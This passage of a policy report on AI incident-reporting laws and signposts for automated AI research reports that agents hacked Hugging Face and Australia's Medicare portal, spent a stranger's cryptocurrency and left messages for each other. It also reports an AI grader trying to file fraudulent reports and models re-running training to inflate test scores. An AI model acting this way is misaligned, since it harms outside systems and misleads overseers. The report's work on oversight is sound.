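| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage safety risks | No section in the act | Protects staff who manage safety risks | General whistleblower directive |

California, New York and Illinois all shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the Illinois act takes effect on the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

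All of these reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer can avoid triggering them by not looking for incidents. Careful wording can still limit delay. Under the final text published by the New York State Senate (2026), the reporting period starts once a developer has learned enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its managers have not yet classified the event. Otherwise, a company could gain weeks by postponing that decision.

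Illinois forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but this protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have their compliance independently audited every year, which California and New York do not require. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and its pay must not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform.

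### Fines too small to make reporting pay

The table applies the self-reporting condition to the largest fines, showing the highest cost of reporting that each fine would outweigh at a given chance of detection. The EU figure assumes a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The $30 million fine comes from an earlier version of New York's law, which set fines of $10 million and then $30 million before negotiators cut them by 90%, according to Mondaq.

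| Maximum fine | 10% chance of detection | 50% chance | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $30 million (New York's earlier version) | $3 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| $600 million (EU) | $60 million | $300 million | $600 million |

If reporting an incident would trigger a rule that costs the developer $50 million, none of the state fines is large enough to deter concealment, even if the authorities are certain to discover it. The EU fine is large enough with a 10% chance of detection, but only if the Commission would impose close to the maximum, which seems unlikely for a first offence.

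The state laws also give developers a reason to stay silent when an incident reveals another violation. In Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to report. Suppose an incident happened because the company ignored its framework. If it reports the incident, it may be fined $1 million. If it conceals the incident, it risks that fine plus up to $3 million for concealment, but with a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most $400,000.

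Companies also report incidents for reasons other than avoiding fines. They may fear lawsuits, leaks by employees or the loss of customers who learn of a cover-up. OpenAI has published many incidents that no American law required it to report. But it chooses what to disclose, and could stop if disclosure became expensive.

### The incidents of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its models had acted against instructions or without permission. On 16 September it added six cases and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. They dated from January to 6 October, but most had happened in May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

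The table gives the dates for cases where enough of them are public. A dash means that the accounts give no date.

| Case | Event | OpenAI found it | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents flood a German wiki with edits | From mid-May | Weeks before September | – | Early September, by outsiders |
| Agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
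| Model pays with a stranger's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | – | Mid-October |
| Three more cases, including one in which an agent took hospital data from a government website | June | August or September for two of them | – | Mid-October |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | – | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| AI grader tries to file fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | – | By 16 October |

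The Medicare case has the fullest record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get into one health agency's data, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

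The breach therefore went undiscovered for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before telling the government. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The public found out when the prime minister announced it, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

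A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied from 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day rule would have saved 14 days. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before discovery, which only better monitoring could reduce. Nor would either have shortened the nine days the warning spent inside the Australian government. That required a named recipient with orders to pass the warning on.

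In the cryptocurrency case, discovery also took longer than publication. The incident went undiscovered for more than two months, then was published within about six weeks. In the wiki case, by contrast, OpenAI knew for weeks that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum, but didn't tell the public. Outside researchers then published the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* relays the company's explanation that the case was similar to ones it had already shared.

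The Hugging Face case shows how hard it can be to say when a company discovered something. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. A legal deadline could have started running in May if the team's knowledge counted as the company's, or on 20 July if it ran only from when security staff connected the evidence.

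The list dates from mid-October, so any October incident on it must have been found quickly. The one October case, which was found and published within ten days, is therefore weak evidence that detection has improved. The number of cases after June may also be low partly because OpenAI had not yet found some incidents.

American law probably would not have required reports of these cases. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover them. The Hugging Face case might fit the category for models that deceive their developers, but OpenAI would have had to judge that its agents had used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. In Europe, the wiki case fits neither the code's category for security breaches nor its category for serious harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms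 the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The number of reported incidents is a product of four quantities:

reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share detected × share reported.

Suppose use doubles while the risk per use stays the same. If developers also go from detecting 20% of incidents to 60%, and from reporting half of those they detect to all of them, reports will rise twelvefold while actual incidents only double.

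All four quantities probably changed in 2026. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, and reviewed old records. Other companies then looked for similar cases and found some. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later described wider misbehaviour than they had at first. New York and Illinois allow but do not require a developer to amend its first report, so an early underestimate could stay on file.

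The count also depends on what someone treats as one incident. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies, and a social network company found a fourth, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). All four involved the same mistake by a contractor, Irregular, which had given the models internet access during tests. A regulator could record them as four incidents or as one, whereas the thousands of wiki edits count as a single case.

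One study tried to tell whether AI misbehaviour was increasing or just getting more publicity. According to OraCore's news summary *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the researchers searched more than 180,000 conversations that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour. Cases rose faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so extra attention alone doesn't explain the increase. Growing use of agents might explain it, and the sample includes only conversations that people chose to share.

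### How a count punishes the developer that looks hardest

Suppose a rule applies to any developer with more than 50 reported incidents a year. One developer has 100 incidents and finds and reports 80 of them. Another has 300, but monitors so little that it finds and reports only 30. The rule applies to the safer developer but not the more dangerous one. The safer developer could escape the rule by cutting its monitoring until it found 50 or fewer incidents. This would save it money, so in the threshold model the cost of a safer-looking reading is negative.

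Real incident counts are just as lopsided. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied two further cases anonymously. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI mostly reflects which company published detailed descriptions, so it does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. A trigger set at ten public incidents would have applied only to Anthropic.

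A penalty for slow discovery would similarly discourage companies from looking for past incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and a company that never searched would have no late discoveries to explain. A regulator can safely penalise the time between discovery and report, but not the time before discovery.

### Protected reporting in aviation

Airlines faced the same problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

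The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

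Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment for honest mistakes. The air traffic company Naviair received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Flying in Denmark is very unlikely to have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from people reporting incidents they would previously have kept quiet about.

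Those reports helped identify hazards, but their number would have been useless as a trigger. NASA also warns that its voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. An AI regulator could use incident reports to decide what to investigate, but not use their number as a trigger. It could waive fines for developers that promptly report an unintentional incident, including fines for any framework violation the report reveals. Victims should keep their right to sue, since a company with no liability would have less reason to prevent incidents.

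The comparison is imperfect because Danish controllers were individuals afraid of losing their jobs, while an AI developer also worries about competitors, investors and new regulation. Immunity from a $1 million fine won't remove those worries. Confidentiality may matter more, and the three state laws already provide it by exempting reports from public-records requests. However, this exemption also prevents outsiders from checking what a company has reported.

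### Reports from victims and outside researchers

Others sometimes found the incidents of 2026 before developers did. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in three days before an OpenAI security alert led to the discovery of the agents responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. The agents had also written their queries and a user's access key into a log that anyone could read.

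All three state laws let members of the public report incidents. New York and Illinois require officials to review developers' reports but make reviewing the public's reports optional. Requiring officials to review reports from affected organisations would take little effort and give a regulator evidence outside the developer's control.

Outside reports can also help estimate how many incidents a developer leaves out. Suppose outsiders find ten incidents without the developer's help, and the developer had already reported four of them. If those ten are typical, the developer reports about 40% of its incidents, so if it has reported 20 in total, the true number is probably around 50. That number is likely to be too low, because outsiders and the developer will probably find the same conspicuous incidents. Random checks of the developer's logs would help find the others, just as official visits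 in Norway found violations that self-audits missed.

News-based monitors are another outside source. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that sorts news stories about AI into incidents and hazards. Its entry on the Hugging Face case, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), has an AI-written summary based on press coverage. Such a monitor is cheap to run and covers many countries, but it can't include an incident until a journalist has reported it.

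### Rates and totals

Dividing incidents by the amount of use makes developers of different sizes easier to compare. Thirty incidents in 30 billion agent actions is a lower rate than 20 in 10 billion. The regulator has to define an action carefully, because a developer could otherwise lower its rate by splitting one task into many small steps or adding millions of trivial ones. The regulator also needs to know how thoroughly each developer looks for incidents.

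Total harm can grow even as the rate of incidents per use falls. If use grows tenfold while the rate halves, there will be five times as many incidents. A regulator could use rates to judge how careful a developer is, and the estimated total number of incidents, weighted by severity, to judge whether society needs more protection.

### What outsiders can learn about use

Governments can measure some changes in AI use without asking frontier developers. AISI examined about 177,000 tools that programmers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools let a model do things such as read a database, edit files or send a payment. Tools that could change something outside the model, rather than only gather or analyse information, rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that half of the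 agents people downloaded were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

Download figures for the tools AI agents use are a useful signpost for a policy that assumes people closely supervise what agents do. They give earlier warning than harm does, and no single developer can easily change them, because thousands of programmers publish the tools. But they measure use imperfectly, because automated downloads inflate them and companies' private tools don't appear in them. They also don't show what anyone did with a tool or whether a person approved each step.

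Open-weight models leave the largest gap in incident reports, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model may honestly have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer's monitoring would detect such a worm. A report of zero incidents from the developer of an open-weight model is therefore almost no evidence of safety.

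Matias and Zhang propose extending incident reporting across the supply chain, which could include companies that host models and those that build and deploy agents. They also want common standards for what counts as an incident and cheaper ways to report one, because they think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Wider duties would add many more reporters with less to gain from hiding a model's faults. But they would also burden small firms, and criminals using open models would not comply.

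### Use inside the developer

None of these outside measures covers how a developer uses its own unreleased models. The agents that breached the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were internal, and outsiders noticed the Hugging Face attack only because it reached someone else's computers. An agent that copied files, sabotaged an experiment or disabled monitoring inside the developer's network would leave no trace for a victim or a researcher to find.

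The state laws address this gap by requiring large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In New York and Illinois, these are due every three months unless the developer and the state agree on another reasonable schedule. The summaries could give officials their earliest view of an unreleased model. But the developer decides what to assess and writes the summary, and a model can improve a lot in three months. Officials would need access to the logs to learn how much of a company's research its models were doing, or how often those models broke the rules.

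## A worked set of signposts for automated AI research

Research on AI may be the most important internal use of a developer's models, because it affects how soon every other danger arrives. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI calls this delegation "AI R&D automation". If the research no longer needed people, it would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

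### The proposed pause and its critics

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a possible law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version, which covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers it far too short.

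The wait would slow progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier written of gaining "an extra year or two".

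A waiting period may be more useful if it is used for an examination. METR's study of research at Anthropic ran for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, so a study of the same length would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit big companies. He also argues that compliance would cost small model builders proportionally more than large labs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. That is a fair objection to compulsory audits, since a small company's audit may cost nearly as much as a large one's. It is a less convincing objection to the wait if the wait covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does. A smaller company could then use its weaker model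 at once while the leader waited. Exempting small developers and charging the largest ones for the reviews would address much of the remaining concern about costs. Anthropic would still gain if Congress required procedures that Anthropic already follows and its rivals don't.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that anyone can enforce a ban on self-improvement without defining the term. It is unclear whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica is more open to short delays for safety testing, but asks who would decide that a model had passed. A fixed wait avoids part of the definition problem because it covers all capability research, however much of it the AI does. But the developer could relabel capability research as safety research, and some work really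 is both.

Others think the proposal is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. If he is right, the decision node has already passed, and signposts could only help decide when to resume research.

### The assumption to watch

A government that lets the research continue for now assumes that no developer will use AI to speed up its research so much that models improve faster than outsiders can test them and add safeguards. AISI warns that such a speed-up could happen. The rest of the policy also depends on this assumption, because triggers for biology and hacking that looked early enough will fire too late if AI doubles the pace of progress.

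The government could set the danger level at twice the old pace of progress, the figure used in Anthropic's own policy. Nobody has shown that safeguards start to fall behind at that pace, but at least one leading developer has accepted the figure.

### Research tasks set by outsiders

The first candidate signpost is a research problem that a model must solve alone, such as Epoch AI's InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that in this test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better post-training technique. Their results were compared with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

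On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for Sol's slower training and excluding improvements outside the task. Fable did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Anyone using such a test as a signpost would have to recheck the model's work.

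The test also soon became unreliable. GPT-6 Astra, released before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, got the highest score, but it had probably memorised the human paper. It searched the starting code for the method's initials. A government would therefore need a steady supply of unpublished research results and would have to keep them from developers.

A model's failure might also reflect poor tools. R&D World describes another study in which agents attempted whole research projects. One agent stopped seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, with about 100 hours left. Before the experiment, two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed said limitations in the agents' software might explain a failed run, but nearly every failure recurred in a rerun with different software.

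Some evidence points the other way. According to the blog Noahpinion, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Results like these depend heavily on the problem used, so the developer shouldn't be the one to choose the problem.

### How much faster the developer is moving

A model that cannot do research alone may still make researchers much faster. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that the increase implies researchers had become more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes each line of code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

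Asking the staff has not worked well either. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR (2026) found in February that programmers kept tasks out of a controlled trial, the usual way to settle such a question, when they dreaded doing them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most.

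The pace at which a developer's models improve is a better signpost, because the assumption is about that pace. METR measured it at Anthropic with about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more at the start.

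*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubled pace of progress is compatible with the much larger gains that employees describe. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, improving algorithms three times as fast takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Later discoveries are harder, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers must now work about ten times as fast. A trigger set at staff working twice as fast would therefore fire long before the overall pace of progress had doubled.

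Anthropic may already have passed its own threshold. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

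Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to the threshold.

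### Computing by research agents

A regulator could also track how much computing power a developer's AI agents use for research. This could provide an early signal, because agents have to run experiments before the results improve a new model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt, and that tokens generated per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Neither fact shows what share of OpenAI's research computing the agents used, which a regulator would need to know.

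More computing doesn't always mean more research, as when Sol quickly spent $3,000. A more efficient agent could do the same work with fewer tokens, so the reading might fall while AI's contribution grew. The developer could also record research agents as product testing, so inspectors would have to sample the jobs running on its computers and check what they were for.

### The gap between internal and public models

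The last candidate is the time between a model's first wide use inside the company and its release. During that time, the model can help build its successor while outsiders are still testing an older one. For example, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it.

METR has shown that outsiders can examine such models. For a report described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR later studied research at Anthropic using records and interviews, and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

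Penalizing developers for this gap could do harm, because the easiest way to close it is to release the model sooner. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. This pause widens the gap. A regulator should use the gap to decide which model to examine and how urgently, not to justify imposing a delay.

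| Signpost | Relevance | Delay | Who holds the data | Cheapest way to distort it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks | High for full automation, lower for AI that assists people | Weeks per test | Whoever runs the test | Supply a weaker version or make little effort | Secret tasks run by outsiders on the current internal model |
| Pace of model progress | High | Months | Developer, with public data on released models | Choose a faster baseline period or slower-moving benchmarks | Fixed baseline and access to unreleased scores |
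| Computing by research agents | Moderate | Days, with access to logs | Developer | Record research as testing or product work | Random samples of jobs |
| Internal–public gap | Indirect | Days, if the developer registers each model | Developer until release | Release sooner, or label the internal model a test version | Dated copies of models and logs of first use |

### Setting the trigger for pace

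Suppose the government accepts twice the old pace as the danger level. METR took about three months from starting its study to publishing the result. If officials need another month to decide and two more to put a response into effect, the total delay D is six months. Suppose also that the pace doubles in a year, as it may have done at Anthropic. The timing rule then gives a trigger of

2 × 2^(−6/12) ≈ 1.4 times the old pace.

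If Anthropic's pace had risen smoothly from its old level in October 2025 to twice that level in October 2026, it would have passed 1.4 times the old level in about April. Officials would have seen the result in July, and the response would have been in place by October. The real delay would probably have been longer, because it takes several models to tell a new trend from one unusually good release.

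The trigger must also allow for the manipulation margin. In a hypothetical example, lowering the measured pace by 0.1 costs the developer $50 million, mostly in expected fines. If crossing the trigger leads to a 75-day wait that costs the developer $150 million, the margin is 0.3 and the trigger drops to 1.1. That is at the bottom of METR's range of estimates, so a developer with no real acceleration could easily cross it by chance. If crossing the trigger leads only to a $10 million review, the margin is 0.02 and the trigger can stay at about 1.4.

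It is hard to guess how much a wait would hurt a company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a 75-day wait could use up much of a company's lead if its rivals did not have to wait. Yet Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its own measures. Investors evidently weren't alarmed by a voluntary 14-day wait, but that is weak evidence of how they would react to a compulsory 75-day one.

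The government can more easily influence how hard it is to lower the reading. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. A developer free to correct its old scores could lower the ratio with almost no effort. The government should therefore fix the baseline and the benchmarks in advance, and have outsiders approve any correction.

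### Combining the signposts

The government could combine three signposts: the research tasks, the pace of progress and the agents' computing. Suppose each gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases and misses 30% of dangerous ones, and that the errors are independent. If the government acts when any one signpost is triggered, it avoids a false alarm only when none of the three gives one, so its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. It misses a danger only when all three do, which happens in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of dangerous cases. The error rates for the other rules can be calculated in the same way.

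| Rule | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One signpost alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 65.7% |

The better rule depends on how much harm the response would do if it proved needless. If acting late does nine times as much harm as acting needlessly, "any one" does less expected harm than "two of three" once the government thinks danger is more than 12.5% likely. For a milder response, where acting late does 50 times as much harm as acting needlessly, that threshold falls to 2.5%. One signal can therefore be enough to request an explanation, while a delay should usually require two.

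These figures no longer hold if one developer controls all three signposts. Suppose that in one dangerous case out of five the developer hides the evidence from all of them, perhaps by withholding its best model from the testers, leaving its scores out of the trend and recording its research as product work. In the other four cases, each signpost independently misses 12.5% of the time. Each signpost still misses 30% of dangers overall, so a regulator that checked them one by one would see no change. But "any one" now misses 20.2% of dangers instead of 2.7%, while the miss rate for "two of three" rises only slightly, to 23.4%. "Any one" is still the more sensitive rule, but it has lost most of its advantage.

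An honest error can also affect all three measurements at once. If a developer is slow to register a new model, for example, all three will omit it. A fourth signpost from the same company would do little to help. It would help more to have government testers run the research tasks, outside evaluators calculate the pace, and inspectors sample the computing jobs, with each group reporting separately. The developer still supplies the model and the logs, so the government should also keep one signpost that needs no cooperation, such as the pace of released models, even though it would react late.

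In late 2026, models perform poorly on Epoch AI's research task, but METR's central estimate puts Anthropic's pace well above 1.4. Both can be true, because AI can speed up people's research without being able to do a whole project alone. Under the "any one" rule, Anthropic would already have to give the government an explanation. Whether the "two of three" rule would be triggered depends on how much computing Anthropic's research agents use, which outsiders don't know.

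### Explanation, review or an automatic limit

A duty to explain is a small burden, so developers have little reason to avoid triggering it. But an explanation is only useful if someone competent checks it. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, but accepted the claim because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. Officials should receive the private version of any explanation, since the public version in August left out how close the estimate was to the threshold.

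An outside review takes longer and costs more, but it can test the developer's claims. Anthropic gave METR more access than it had expected, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests and decide which evidence the public saw. If the law required such a review, the reviewers would need the right to test the unreleased model and to give officials the full findings in confidence.

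An automatic limit, such as the 60- to 90-day wait, guards against officials hesitating to act, as it does in banking, but it would sometimes stop useful research for no reason. The wait would be easier to justify if the time were used for something.

The three responses could therefore form a sequence:

1. When any one signpost crosses its trigger, the developer has 14 days to explain the reading and hand over the records behind it.
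2. When two of the three do, outside reviewers examine the newest model. The developer may not use it for capability research until they finish, or for 90 days, whichever is shorter.
3. If the reviewers find that the model is speeding up research faster than safeguards can keep pace, the regulator can extend the wait.

The 90-day limit protects the developer from slow reviewers, but it also gives the developer a reason to delay them. The clock should stop whenever the developer holds back a record or a model that the reviewers have requested.
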